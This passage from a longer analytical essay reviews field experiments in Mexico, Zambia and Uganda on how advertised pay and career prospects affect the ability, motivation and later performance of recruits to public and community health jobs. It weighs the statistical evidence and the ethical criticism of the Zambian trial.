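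It is less clear that this is evidence against using low pay as a filter. About 65 percent of earners in these regions made less than the lower salary, and about 80 percent made less than the higher one. Applicants at the low-salary sites had earned 3,480 pesos on average in their previous jobs, so the 3,750 pesos offered there was a modest raise for a typical applicant. In Delfgaauw and Dur's model, low pay works as a filter because it requires people to give something up, and few of these applicants had to. Dal Bó and colleagues acknowledge that quality and motivation might conflict at other salaries or in other kinds of job.

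A more basic problem is that candidates described their own motives in an exam for a job. Nobody told them whether the questionnaire would count. It didn't, but a sensible candidate would have assumed that it might, and could easily have guessed which answers a government wants from someone who will work with poor communities.

People change their answers to personality questions when something is at stake. Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025), in *Testing personality in student selection*, compared two sets of answers from 448 applicants for teacher training in Austria. The applicants first filled in a voluntary questionnaire that had no bearing on admission, and later answered the same questions in the entrance exam. Scores on all five traits rose, and emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, rose the most, from 3.48 to 3.97 on a five-point scale. This increase is about five times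 the difference in neuroticism between the two kinds of site in Mexico.

People may exaggerate in the same way when asked about public service. Kim and Kim (2016), in *Social Desirability Bias in Measuring Public Service Motivation*, tested for this in Korea with a list experiment. Some respondents see a list of harmless statements, and others see the same list with a sensitive statement added. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their answer to the sensitive one. The difference between the groups' averages shows what share of people really agree with it. Kim and Kim found that people overstated their motivation when asked directly, and that some groups did so more than others.

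Exaggeration by candidates would bias Dal Bó and colleagues' comparison of the sites only if one salary group exaggerated more than the other, since equal exaggeration would cancel out. People competing for 5,000 pesos had more to gain from a good impression, and Bill, Melchers and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Situational and Dispositional Antecedents of Faking Intentions* that students were slightly more inclined to fake in an interview when competition for the job was strong. But candidates who had heard the lower figure might have exaggerated their devotion to explain why they wanted the job. In that case, the higher salary improved motivation by more than the difference in scores.

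Weissenbacher and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring. The rise in the Austrian applicants' scores was hardly related to how much they valued a place, though the few questions measuring this were not very reliable. More intelligent applicants did inflate their conscientiousness and emotional stability somewhat more, which is a concern because the higher salary attracted more intelligent people. But the effect is too small to matter much. Applied to the difference in test scores in Mexico, it would account for less than 0.02 of the 0.10-point gap in neuroticism.

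If the higher salary truly lowered motivation by 0.1 on the index, the high-salary candidates would have had to exaggerate by about 0.19 more than the others to produce the measured rise of 0.09. In Austria, the entire effect of having a place at stake was around 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations for every trait except emotional stability. A pay difference of a third would have to produce most of that effect again, on top of whatever exaggeration the job itself had already caused. This seems unlikely, although motivation to serve may be easier to exaggerate than extraversion. A hidden decline of a few hundredths is quite possible, though.

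Dal Bó and colleagues give several reasons to trust the candidates' answers. Candidates signed an honour code and gave contact details for previous employers, which implied that someone might check. Companies also use similar tests when they hire. Most importantly, checks in the study's appendix suggest that the correlations don't come from people misreporting their earnings or attitudes, or from some groups trying harder on the intelligence test. These reasons support the findings on ability better than those on motivation, because a former employer can confirm a salary but not a belief in social justice, and a candidate who wants to seem clever can raise their intelligence test score only by trying harder.

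The games were meant to get closer to behaviour than a questionnaire does, but the money was imaginary. Dal Bó and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often choose similarly in paid and unpaid games, and they report that their candidates' choices fit with the charitable and civic activities they claimed. However, at least four fifths of the candidates said they would give the stranger between 20 and 25 pesos, and the median was exactly half, so the game did little to separate generous people from the rest. With real money, giving the fair-sounding answer would have cost the candidates something, which is why Gans-Morse (2022) used paid games in research on public service motivation and unethical conduct.

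The job offers provide another check on the index, because in the model a more motivated candidate is more likely to accept an offer, other things being equal. In Mexico, a candidate who scored one point higher on the index was 2.4 percentage points less likely to take the job, with a standard error of 4.4, after adjustment for salary, schooling, intelligence, previous wage, personality and sex. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest positive effect, but it gives no evidence that candidates with higher scores wanted the job more.

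Dal Bó and colleagues also did not study how the agents performed, as both they and J-PAL point out. They cite research that links public service motivation to better work in public jobs, but much research of this kind relies on self-reports. Measuring the agents' performance on the job would not have isolated the selection effect, because the agents kept earning different salaries, whereas the health workers in the Zambian experiment all worked on the same terms.

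## Zambia: career prospects for community health workers

In 2010, Zambia's Ministry of Health was creating a new civil service post, the community health assistant. The assistants would take over basic care in remote areas from informal health workers, often volunteers, organized by churches and charities. A ministry official asked economists, including Oriana Bandiera, what would happen if the job offered a career. As Bandiera later told the American Economic Association for *Finding the best person for the job* (2020), he asked, "will we get people with less sense of community?"

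In response, Ashraf and colleagues designed an experiment that measured how well the recruits did the job, which the Mexican experiment did not. They followed the recruits for 18 months in the field, where everyone worked on the same terms.

### Two posters for one job

The ministry wanted two assistants for each of 167 communities in 48 districts. They would spend four days out of five visiting households, advising families on health and referring them to clinics. The average health post had only 1.5 staff, so two more people could make a large difference. Assistants started on $290 a month and nurses on $530, which made promotion valuable. An assistant had to wait two years before applying for a higher post and then needed further training, for example at nursing school, though she could keep her salary while she studied.

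Ashraf and colleagues paired districts with similar levels of schooling, mostly within the same province, and picked one of each pair at random for the career posters. These had the phrase "gain skills and boost your career" and listed more senior jobs, such as nurse, that an assistant might reach. The service posters in the other districts had the line "Want to serve your community?" and listed benefits such as learning to prevent illness among family and neighbours. Both had the same layout and gave the same required qualifications. Neither mentioned a wage, because the government hadn't set one yet.

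The posters differed in more than the prospect of promotion. The career poster also invited people to join a highly trained health service and meet medical experts, and it didn't mention neighbours. The service poster promised that an assistant would be a respected leader in her community. The experiment therefore can't show which part of the job description mattered. Ashraf and colleagues considered using a neutral poster that listed no benefits, but then they would have been measuring the effect of advertising any benefit at all.

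The researchers randomized whole districts because most people would hear about the job from district officials, who also received a short script that matched their poster. This made it unlikely that anyone would see both versions. But 48 districts are a small sample, however many people apply in each, so only fairly large differences can be distinguished from chance.

The people who got the job then trained together for a year, and all of them received the same information about careers in the civil service.

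### Fifty beans

The design works only if the posters gave recruits different beliefs about the job and the training then removed the difference. To check this, Ashraf and colleagues gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards, each naming a benefit of the job, according to how much that benefit mattered. Because the number of beans was fixed, recruits could not rate every benefit as very important.

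When they arrived at the training school in June 2011, recruits from the career districts put an average of 8.2 beans on a good future career, and recruits from the service districts put 6.0. On serving the community, the averages were 19.9 and 21.8. The two groups put nearly the same number of beans on good pay, so the career posters don't seem to have raised wage expectations. By the spring of 2013, when the recruits had finished training and worked for some months, the averages were 8.0 and 7.6 for a career and 18.2 and 18.6 for service. Most of the change was among the service recruits, who still had to learn about the job's career prospects when they arrived.

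This is good evidence that the two groups ended up with similar beliefs, but it fits less well with the idea that they were different kinds of people. A recruit divides her beans based on both what she thinks the job offers and what she wants from it, so people who stayed more ambitious should have kept more beans on the career card. The beans may be too crude a measure to show this difference.

Service was the most popular card in both groups, before and after training. Zulu, Kinsman and colleagues (2014) interviewed 12 of the first assistants in one district for *Hope and despair* and also found that a passion to serve was among their reasons for taking the job. The recruits may have been saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, especially because the job title includes the word "community".

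### Who applied

The posters drew 2,457 applications. Of these, 1,804 met the formal requirements and 1,585 came for an interview, where they also filled in a questionnaire. The table shows four traits for the interviewed applicants and for the people hired. The middle column shows what these traits would have been if each health post had picked its two assistants at random, based on 1,000 simulated draws. Each cell gives the career districts first and the service districts second.

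| | Interviewed | Hired at random | Hired by panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| School exam score | 24.8 / 23.3 | 24.9 / 23.1 | 27.2 / 25.6 |
| Science exams passed | 1.44 / 1.24 | 1.43 / 1.26 | 1.55 / 1.46 |
| Aims for a higher post | 25% / 19% | 27% / 19% | 36% / 25% |
| Prosociality | 2.34 / 2.51 | 2.46 / 2.54 | 2.55 / 2.55 |

The career posters attracted people with better exam results (p = 0.02) and more ambition (p = 0.03). Exam scores were modestly higher, by about 0.16 standard deviations, and the difference appeared across the whole range of scores. The number of interviewed applicants per post was, if anything, slightly lower in the career districts (8.7 against 10.0, p = 0.61). This fits Ashraf and colleagues' theory, in which better prospects can both attract strong candidates and discourage weak ones.

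The measure of prosociality was the average of the answers to two questions. One asked whether the applicant saw herself still living in the community in five to ten years. The other asked her to choose among pictures of two circles, labelled "self" and "community", that overlapped to different degrees. The paper's account of the scoring is hard to reconcile with averages above 2, so the results are easier to interpret in standard deviations. The career applicants scored 0.17 lower, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a larger change in standard deviations than the rise in exam scores.

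It is also much less certain, with a p-value of 0.24 that rises to 0.42 in a reshuffling test like the one used in Mexico. Yet the abstract of the 2020 paper includes the unqualified claim that career opportunities attract "less prosocial applicants". Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2014) had written in the abstract of a working paper on the same experiment that career incentives attracted better-qualified people "without displacing pro-social preferences". The published estimate is too imprecise to support either statement, since it is compatible with both no change and a fall large enough to concern the ministry.

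Ashraf and colleagues included the first question in the index to separate people who would stay in their community because they cared about it from people who would stay for other reasons. But the question also gives a lower score to ambitious people who care about their community and expect to leave. An applicant who hopes to become a doctor, for example, will probably expect to leave her village however much she cares about it. Since the career posters attracted more ambitious people, part of the gap in measured prosociality may reflect the difference in ambition.

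Ashraf and colleagues ranked the applicants at each post by exam score and found no difference in prosociality between the two groups among the top three. The career applicants scored lower on prosociality only further down the ranking. The researchers' theory predicts this pattern, since a very able person has good alternatives and will apply only if she cares about the work. But the estimates for each rank are also imprecise, and the researchers can't reject the hypothesis that prosociality was the same in both groups at every rank.

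### What the hiring panels rewarded

A panel of five chose the two assistants for each post. It consisted of a district health official, someone from the local health centre and three members of the neighbourhood health committee. The government asked panels to prefer women and people who had done similar work, but let the panels decide.

Ashraf and colleagues estimated how much each trait raised an applicant's chance of nomination. An applicant who did not aim for a higher position and was not in the top three at her health post for exam score or prosociality had a 9 percent chance. The table shows how many percentage points each trait added, with standard errors in brackets.

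| | Career districts | Service districts |
|---|---|---|
| Top three in exam score | 19 (3) | 15 (4) |
| Aims for a higher post | 11 (4) | 6 (3) |
| Top three in prosociality | 3 (3) | 7 (3) |

Good exam results mattered most in both groups. Having relatives among village leaders or health centre staff made no detectable difference, which is encouraging where government jobs are scarce. Ashraf and colleagues conclude that panels valued all three traits and applied the same standards everywhere. That is possible, since none of the differences between the groups is statistically significant. But in the career districts the weight on prosociality can't be distinguished from zero, and the panels there may have cared less about it than about ambition.

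Even so, the career recruits scored 2.55 on prosociality, compared with the 2.46 expected from a lottery. In the service districts, panels seemed to put more weight on prosociality, but their recruits also scored 2.55, almost the same as the 2.54 expected from a lottery. Ashraf and colleagues explain the equal scores by proposing that able applicants in the career districts also tended to be prosocial, so a panel that chose mainly on exam results would have selected prosocial recruits too.

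The gap of 0.08 under random hiring is only half the gap among all applicants. Each post gets two hires however many people apply, so a post with 20 applicants counts the same as a post with five. The less prosocial career applicants were apparently concentrated at the posts with the most applicants. Random hiring would therefore have reduced the hires' prosociality less than the applicants' averages suggest.

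The estimate of no difference between the two groups of hires is also not very precise. With roughly 160 recruits in each group and a standard deviation of about 0.7, a true difference of 0.1 in either direction could easily go undetected. The result gives no sign that the career posters led panels to hire less devoted people, but it doesn't rule out a small decline in devotion.

### Visits, clinics and children's weight

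By August 2012, 307 assistants had finished training and started work in their home communities. After each household visit, they asked the family to sign a receipt and sent the details to the ministry by text message. Other results came from clinic records and a survey of 738 households with young children. The table gives the main results.

| | Service districts | Difference in career districts | Standard error |
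|---|---|---|---|
| Household visits per assistant, 18 months | 319 | +94 | 37 |
| Community meetings per health post, 18 months | 20.3 | +17.1 | 5.2 |
| Births at a health centre, per quarter | 45.3 | +13.7 | 6.2 |
| Clinic visits by children under five, per quarter | 1,286 | +312 | 98 |
| Infants given polio vaccine, per quarter | 72.4 | +14.6 | 4.8 |
| Children up to date with vaccinations | 5.8% | +4.7 points | 2.0 |
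| Underweight children | 21.0% | −5.3 points | 3.0 |

The career recruits made 29 percent more visits than the service recruits. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 21 to 167 extra visits, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than the estimate. The extra visits weren't shorter, and the career recruits were just as likely to see women and children, their main clients. About a third of the extra visits went to households that would otherwise have had none, and the rest were repeat visits. Both groups reported similar working hours. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that the career recruits planned better, for instance by making appointments, which would save a lot of time where farms are far apart and the roads are bad.

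The assistants reported their own visits by text message, so the more ambitious ones might just have been better at sending the messages. The ministry's monthly records matched the messages quite well in both groups, but the assistants helped produce those records too. Households' recollections were independent evidence but gave weaker support. For every hundred more visits an assistant recorded, the share of households that remembered a visit was only 2 percentage points higher. This may be because many of the extra visits were to families who had already had one.

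The clinic records are more convincing, because senior clinic staff compiled them and they go back to 2011, before the assistants arrived. Ashraf and colleagues could compare the rise in births and check-ups in the two sets of districts. In the career districts, births at health centres rose by an extra 30 percent and visits by young children by an extra 24 percent. There was no sign that these districts had already been improving faster. The increase in births is similar to those found when clinics in Rwanda and Cambodia received performance pay (23 and 25 percent). But the confidence interval for births is very wide, from about 3 to 57 percent.

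The most striking claim is that the share of underweight children fell by 25 percent, from 21.0 percent to about 15.7 percent. Alone, this result isn't significant at the usual 5 percent level. The p-value is 0.11 with a correction for the small number of districts and 0.06 in the reshuffling test. An index that combines severe underweight with severe wasting, which the researchers detected by measuring children's upper arms, gives somewhat stronger evidence (p = 0.045).

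The size of the drop is also a little surprising, because the two groups of recruits differed little in how often they visited households. Service recruits visited each household 1.8 times on average over the 18 months, and career recruits made only about half a visit more. Mothers in the two sets of districts also did equally well on a test of health knowledge. Children may have benefited mainly from the extra clinic visits, where staff weigh them and can treat malnutrition early, or from safer disposal of waste, which was 12 points more common in the career districts. The true effect on weight is also quite likely smaller than 25 percent. The case that the career posters improved health depends more on the number of results pointing the same way than on this one result.

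### Traits nobody measured

If a ministry knew which traits made the career recruits better, it could look for those traits directly, whatever its posters said. To test how well this would work, Ashraf and colleagues identified the five measured traits that best predicted how many visits each service recruit made. Together with some district characteristics, these traits explained 31 percent of the variation in visits among service recruits. The researchers then used the same formula to predict the career recruits' visits from their traits.

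The formula predicted that the career recruits would make 44 more visits than the service recruits. The actual gap was 101 visits before adjustment for local conditions. Measured traits therefore account for 44 percent of the gap, and Ashraf and colleagues attribute the other 56 percent to traits they didn't measure. They compare this to research on teachers, which finds that teachers differ greatly in how much their pupils learn, but that qualifications do little to predict who will be good.

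The exact split is uncertain, because searching for the best predictors in a sample of fewer than 150 people will also turn up some that predict well only by chance.

The calculation still leaves more than half of the gap unexplained. If the ministry had kept the service posters and demanded higher exam scores, it would have turned away weak candidates without attracting any strong ones. It would also have missed whatever made the career recruits better than other recruits with the same scores. Ashraf and colleagues argue that a job's design can attract people whom no list of requirements could identify. They add that strict requirements can make a job a protected privilege, which may attract people who want the privilege.

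Like the selection half of the gain at Safelite, though, the unexplained share is a remainder, so it may include causes other than selection.

### Late news of the career ladder

One such cause is that, by design, the service recruits learned about the career ladder only after they had accepted the job. If the news put them off, they may have made fewer visits for that reason alone. A milder possibility is that the career recruits had a year longer to get used to the idea of promotion and took it more seriously.

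Ashraf and colleagues reply that a reaction to news should fade, whereas the gap in visits was stable. Career recruits made 34 more visits than service recruits in the first six months and 30 more in each of the next two six-month periods. This counts against any effect that wears off. But both groups slowed down a great deal. Service recruits averaged 167 visits in the first six months and only 60 in the last six, so the gap grew from 20 percent of their visits to 51 percent. Able people may have kept up their effort better as the novelty wore off, but the same pattern would appear if the service recruits had slowly become disillusioned.

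They also argue that recruits who disliked the news should have left, but didn't. Only 4 percent of the service recruits dropped out during training. After a year in the field, about 82 percent of both groups were still reporting visits, and the groups differed by 0.2 percentage points (standard error 4.8).

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Anyone who quit during the first year of service had to pay the government a month's wages for each month of that year she hadn't worked. Just over half of the people in these districts who were qualified for the job had done no paid work in the past year. A disappointed assistant would therefore have had good reason to stay and do less. Ashraf and colleagues concede in a footnote that such a reaction may be contributing to the results if it neither fades nor makes people leave.

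The service recruits put 15 percent fewer beans on serving the community after training than before. This could be a sign of disillusionment, but it could also be because they put more beans on the career card, which left fewer for the other cards.

The part of the gap that measured traits explain is harder to attribute to late news. Ashraf and colleagues estimated the link between traits and visits among the service recruits alone, who had all heard the news at the same stage, so its timing can't explain why people with those traits make more visits. If their calculation is roughly right, selection explains at least two fifths of the gap, and only the rest is in dispute. Selection probably explains much of the rest too, because the career recruits likely differed in ways that exam scores and a short questionnaire would miss.

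### The career ladder after the trial

*Motivating Community Health Workers with Career Incentives*, a summary by the research organization Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that both the Zambian government and the World Health Organization have used the results to inform policy. The government later recruited thousands more assistants with posters that stressed careers.

Wintrup (2021), in *Promising careers?*, argued that this did harm, because from 2013 the government recruited assistants on the promise of a career ladder but never built one. He wrote that the recruitment drive offered them "false hope". He based his critique on interviews and fieldwork in Zambia in 2019 and 2020. Wintrup accepted that the government bore responsibility, but he also blamed the trial. In his view, the economists thought of the assistants as civil servants and so overlooked a long debate about community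 health workers, including governments' well-documented reluctance to offer them careers.

In a published commentary, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues agreed that Wintrup had raised important questions about the uses of randomized trials, but said his critique rested on misunderstandings. Wintrup stood by the charge of harm in *Ethics, policy, and politics* (2022) and complained that they had avoided the wider question of whether economists should run such trials in poor countries at all.

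According to a footnote in Ashraf and colleagues' 2020 paper, 5 of the original 307 assistants had applied for higher professional training by 2019, seven years after they started work. Three of them got a place and study leave from the ministry. Advancement was therefore possible but rare, although about three in ten of the people the panels chose had said at the interview that they aimed for a higher post. The figures don't show whether the ambitious assistants who didn't apply had lost interest or saw no realistic chance, but they suggest that ambitious recruits didn't quickly use the job to move into nursing, which had been one of the risks of attracting them.

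Many later recruits were not even paid. Wintrup (2022), in *Health by the people, again?*, reports that by November 2021 the programme had trained 3,191 assistants, but only 52 percent had a salary, 1,354 from the government and 300 from donors. Most of the rest were working as volunteers. Other assistants told him that clinic staff treated them as cleaners. People who answered a poster about a career in the health service had little reason to expect this. It supports Wintrup's claim of harm, though the cause was a lack of money as much as the wording of the posters.

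None of this undermines the finding that the career posters attracted more productive people in 2010, since applicants only had to believe they could be promoted. But it limits what the ministry can infer, because Ashraf and colleagues stopped counting visits in January 2014, about seven months before any assistant had served the two years required to apply for promotion. They therefore measured how ambitious people work while they still expect to be promoted. The career recruits might have become more discouraged than the service recruits once they saw how few assistants were promoted, because promotion mattered more to them.

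The posters may also lose their effect over time. A young woman who sees a career poster today can ask the assistant in her own village whether the job led to a career. If the assistant has worked unpaid for years, the ablest candidates will probably be the first to decide not to apply, because they have the most to give up.

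## Uganda: pay as a signal of what the job is

When a job is new to a village, people have nobody to ask what it is like, so they may infer this from the pay. The models behind the Mexican and Zambian experiments leave out this possibility. In 2012 the development organization BRAC recruited women as community health promoters in parts of rural Uganda where neither BRAC nor the job had existed. The economist Erika Deserranno used this recruitment to test what people infer from pay. She described the experiment in her doctoral thesis, *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), and published it as *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019).

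BRAC's promoters visit households, give health advice and check on pregnant women and new mothers. They also sell goods such as soap, salt, cooking oil and painkillers. BRAC pays them no wage, but lets them keep a margin on their sales that averages 20 percent. The average promoter works about 15 hours a week. The service seems valuable. *Reducing Child Mortality in the Last Mile* (Björkman Nyqvist, Guariso and colleagues, 2019) evaluated this kind of programme in a large randomized trial, and Deserranno cites an earlier version of the paper that found a 27 percent fall in deaths among children under five.

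### Three true statements about earnings

In a 2012 survey, BRAC found that its promoters made between 7,000 and 200,000 Ugandan shillings a month, with an average of 30,000 (about $9). Nobody could predict where in this range a new recruit would fall. Deserranno therefore had three leaflets made that differed only in the line about earnings. The low-pay leaflet gave promoters' monthly earnings as "at least 7,000" shillings, the medium-pay one as "an average of 30,000" and the high-pay one as "up to 200,000". All three statements were true and described the same job.

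BRAC recruits promoters from its microfinance groups, each made up of about 15 local women who can borrow from it. A computer assigned one leaflet to each of 315 groups, with 4,863 members in total. A BRAC officer came unannounced to each group's weekly meeting, and the members filled in a questionnaire about their work and motives before they knew a job was on offer. They then saw the leaflet, and each woman said privately whether she wanted to apply. The officer interviewed the applicants and usually chose one, following guidelines that favoured educated women who valued the job's effect on the community.

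This procedure has two advantages over the Mexican experiment. The women weren't competing for a job when they described their motives, so any exaggeration should have been the same for all three leaflets. Deserranno also had data on the women who didn't apply, so she could see directly whom each leaflet attracted or put off.

Deserranno also wanted to know what the leaflets led women to believe about the job. But asking a woman how much time promoters spend selling might make her think about it and change her decision to apply. So she ran a separate information experiment with 6,845 women in 231 other villages. Each woman saw one of the same leaflets, chosen at random, and answered questions but could not apply. Half estimated what promoters earn, and the other half described the rest of the job.

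Compared with the low-pay leaflet, the high-pay leaflet raised women's expectations of promoters' hourly earnings by 30 percent, and the medium-pay leaflet raised them by 8 percent. The leaflets made no difference to how variable women thought the earnings were, so the high-pay leaflet should not have especially appealed to people who like risk.

Every leaflet mentioned earnings. Deserranno asked 102 women who had seen no figure what a promoter would make in a very bad month and a very good one, and their median guesses were 20,000 and 155,000 shillings. The low-pay leaflet therefore probably lowered expectations, while the high-pay leaflet raised them. The experiment compares underselling a job with overselling it, which is a larger contrast than an ordinary wage increase would create.

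### What women inferred from the figure

Among women who saw the low-pay leaflet, 40.3 percent thought promoters took the job to earn money rather than to improve health in the village. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, the share was 6.9 percentage points higher among those who saw the high-pay leaflet. Deserranno also asked women to divide 12 beans among a promoter's tasks to show how they thought a promoter's time was split, and the high-pay leaflet raised the share they assigned to selling by 10 percent. The medium-pay leaflet changed neither belief. The leaflets did not affect how many hours women expected promoters to work, how hard they thought the tasks were or how well they expected to do them.

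Deserranno builds these beliefs into a simple model. A promoter spends a share λ of her time on health work, which produces a benefit s for the community per unit of time. A potential applicant expects earnings Y, values each unit of money at σ and each unit of community benefit at γ, and has an outside option u. She applies if

σY + γsλ(Y) ≥ u.

λ, the share of health work she expects, now depends on Y. If each extra unit of expected pay lowers λ by b, it changes the job's value to her by σ − γsb. Higher pay then makes the job less attractive to anyone for whom γsb is greater than σ, that is, people who care a lot about the community and relatively little about money. If b is zero, pay does not change the work she expects, so raising it puts nobody off.

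The home-care agency's fifteen possible applicants illustrate this effect. Each applied if pay plus motivation was at least as large as her outside option. At a pay of 4, nine applied, with an average motivation of 2.44. Suppose they believed at that pay that the job was entirely about care, but would infer from a pay of 6 that only a quarter of it is. At the higher pay, someone with a motivation of 4 would get only 1 from the caring part, so she would gain 2 in pay but lose 3 from caring.

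The agency again gets nine applicants, but a person who could earn 6 elsewhere and doesn't care about the work has replaced one who could earn 8 and cares a great deal. Average motivation falls to 2. Hiring the ablest applicant no longer protects the agency from an unmotivated hire, because the ablest applicants are now those who could earn 6 elsewhere, and they may have any level of motivation. Without the inference, the same raise would have brought in three more people and driven nobody away.

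The change of belief in this example is much larger than the one Deserranno measured. If Ugandan women thought that promoters divided their time equally between selling and health work, 10 percent more selling would mean 10 percent less health work, in return for 30 percent more money. A woman would lose interest only if she valued the health work at more than three times the pay. That could well be true of someone who has already done such work unpaid, but probably not of most people. The beans may also understate how much women's impressions changed.

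### Who applied and who got the job

The table shows what happened in the microfinance groups. Its recruit numbers come from a chart in Deserranno's thesis and differ by one or two from those in her text.

| | Low-pay leaflet | Medium-pay leaflet | High-pay leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants per group | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Recruits | 95 | 104 | 104 |
| Recruits who donated nothing | 39% | 59% | 59% |
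| Recruits who donated 1,000 shillings or more | 24% | 10% | 8% |
| Recruits still working after two years | 75 | 72 | 70 |

The high-pay leaflet drew 36 percent more applicants than the low-pay one. It also slightly raised the chance that a group had any applicants, which matters in a village that would otherwise have no promoter.

Deserranno used two questions to measure the women's prosocial motivation before they saw the leaflet. The first was whether a woman had ever volunteered in the health sector, and 8 percent had. The second was which feature of a job she thought was most important: a positive impact on the community, earning money or earning respect. About 42 percent chose the community. These women were more likely than the others to apply when they saw the low-pay leaflet, but not when they saw either of the other two.

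Former volunteers were 36 percent less likely to apply with the high-pay leaflet than with the low-pay one, while women who had never volunteered were three times as likely to apply. The second figure can't describe the actual shares of women who applied. Women who had never volunteered made up 92 percent of the groups, so if three times as many of them had applied, the total would have risen by far more than 36 percent. It presumably comes from an adjusted baseline in Deserranno's regression.

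Her other estimates fit the totals better. Former volunteers were 28 percentage points more likely to apply than other women with the low-pay leaflet, and 12 points more likely with the high-pay one. (The thesis has "percent", but the numbers make sense only as percentage points.) Combined with the size of the applicant pool, this implies that moving from the low-pay to the high-pay leaflet lowered the share applying from about 41 to 31 percent among former volunteers and raised it from about 13 to 19 percent among other women.

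Each leaflet reached only about 130 former volunteers, so these percentages mean that the high-pay leaflet put off between a dozen and twenty of them. The direction of the effect is plausible and consistent with the answers about community impact, but its size is uncertain. Deserranno also entered the trial in a public registry more than two years after it ended (Deserranno 2016, *Financial Incentives as Signals*), so she had not publicly committed to these measures in advance.

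Deserranno also measured how much the recruits gave to charity. Two months after their selection, they received 3,500 shillings for attending a training session and could privately give some of it to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. Recruits from the high-pay groups gave 55 percent less than those from the low-pay groups. They were also 32 percent less likely to have volunteered in the health sector.

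The women's past volunteering is clearer evidence of selection than their donations, because they volunteered before seeing the leaflets and donated afterwards. A woman who had learned to think of the job as a business might have given less than she otherwise would, which would be motivation crowding-out. Deserranno points out that the bias could also go the other way, because recruits who expected to earn more may have felt richer and given more.

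### Staying on and doing the work

Over two years, 27 percent of the promoters dropped out. Compared with recruits from the low-pay groups, the dropout rate was 14 percentage points higher among those from the high-pay groups and 8 points higher among those from the medium-pay groups. As a result, the low-pay leaflet produced the fewest recruits but the most promoters still at work after two years.

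The random assignment of leaflets supports the claim that advertising high earnings led to more departures, but it doesn't show why, because the leaflets changed both who took the job and what they expected from it. The promoters who stayed earned an average of 42,000 shillings a month, so a woman who had joined after reading "up to 200,000" had good reason to be disappointed, while one who had read "at least 7,000" may have been pleasantly surprised.

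Deserranno argues that the difference in departures is largely due to selection. When she controls for the recruits' prosociality, the difference shrinks by 40 percent and is no longer statistically significant. The counts in her thesis give a similar result. Recruits who had donated nothing left at much the same rate with every leaflet (35 percent with the low-pay one and 38 percent with the high-pay one), but they made up a larger share of the high-pay groups. Overall, 79 percent of the low-pay recruits stayed, compared with 67 percent of the high-pay recruits. If donors and non-donors in the high-pay groups had each left at the low-pay rates, 74 percent of the high-pay recruits would have stayed, so the difference in the share of donors accounts for about two fifths of the gap.

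The remaining three fifths could be a real effect even if it isn't statistically significant, because there were only about a hundred recruits per leaflet. Some of it may come from traits that the donations don't capture. Disappointment is another obvious candidate. To test for it, Deserranno used hypothetical lotteries to identify recruits who were especially sensitive to losses, and found that the high-pay leaflet did not make these women more likely than others to leave. This is fairly weak evidence against disappointment, since turning down an imaginary bet may have little to do with how someone reacts to low earnings.

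As in Zambia, a bad reaction to what recruits learned after taking the job would exaggerate the effect attributed to selection.

The results on performance have the same weakness. Recruits from the high-pay groups visited fewer households than those from the low-pay groups and did fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers, though they made about as much from sales. Their supervisors also rated them 9 percent lower. But Deserranno counted a promoter's work as zero after she left, so these figures combine how well women worked with how long they stayed. Among the 267 promoters who were still active when the monthly records began, most of the differences were not statistically significant.

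A survey of households gives better evidence about the quality of the work. Promoters were supposed to give priority to homes with a pregnant woman or a recent birth, which take longer to find and to visit. These homes were 11 percentage points more likely than others to have had a visit in the low-pay villages, but no more likely in the high-pay villages. The pattern remained when Deserranno looked only at promoters who were still working, so departures can't explain it. The high-pay recruits may have cared more about sales, and a pregnant customer is worth no more to a seller than any other customer.

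Deserranno also reports that prosocial recruits stayed longer and did better work. Former volunteers were 13 percentage points less likely to drop out and, by Deserranno's estimate, performed 17 percent better. These are correlations, because nobody can assign prosociality at random. Women who had volunteered in the health sector also had experience of the work and knew what it involved. Women who had named community impact as the most important feature of a job were no more likely to stay than the rest. BRAC may therefore have benefited more from recruiting experienced volunteers than from recruiting altruistic people in general.

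J-PAL reports that after the study, BRAC began to put more emphasis on the voluntary side of the job and less on the earnings when recruiting. The dropout rate was about 72 percent higher with the high-pay leaflet, but the share of recruits who stayed differed by less than a fifth. Deserranno's thesis therefore overstates the benefit of BRAC's new approach when it claims that modest advertising could raise retention by 72 percent.

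### Telling a signal from ordinary pay

The Uganda results don't contradict Dal Bó and colleagues' model, which doesn't cover what applicants infer about a job from its pay. The model may describe the response to the medium-pay leaflet quite well, because that leaflet raised expected earnings slightly without changing what women thought the job was for. As the model predicts in that case, the leaflet attracted more women who had never volunteered, and Deserranno found no significant drop in applications from those who had.

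Yet recruits from the medium-pay groups were almost as ungenerous as those from the high-pay groups. Deserranno attributes part of this to the BRAC officers, whose choices in the medium-pay groups widened a small difference among the applicants. Whatever the full explanation is, it doesn't seem to require a signal about the job, and the same may be true of much of the drop in donations in the high-pay groups.

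The best evidence that pay signalled what the job was is that fewer former volunteers applied when expected pay was high, which cannot happen in the basic model. Competition could explain this if these women expected to lose to stronger candidates, but that is less likely because they had nothing to lose by applying and decided in private. Another possible explanation is that they worried about looking greedy. Deserranno replies that women who cared most about earning respect were equally likely to apply whichever leaflet they saw, although a former volunteer may value her reputation without ranking it first.

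Deserranno sees the elasticity of labour supply as further evidence that pay acted as a signal. Between the low-pay and high-pay leaflets, each 1 percent rise in expected hourly earnings brought 1.16 percent more applicants. She contrasts this with an elasticity of 2.15 in Mexico, where higher pay did not seem to discourage devoted applicants. But the Mexican figure also includes acceptance of job offers. For applications alone it was about 0.8, lower than in Uganda, so the comparison does not support the signal explanation.

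A more basic gap is that the women who described the job and those who decided whether to apply were different people. Women in the information experiment were on average ten years older than the microfinance members, and most of them farmed, while two thirds of the members ran some other kind of business. Deserranno shows that the leaflets had similar effects on expected earnings when she compares only women who resemble the members. But she can't observe whether the former volunteers who stayed away did so because they thought the job was commercial.

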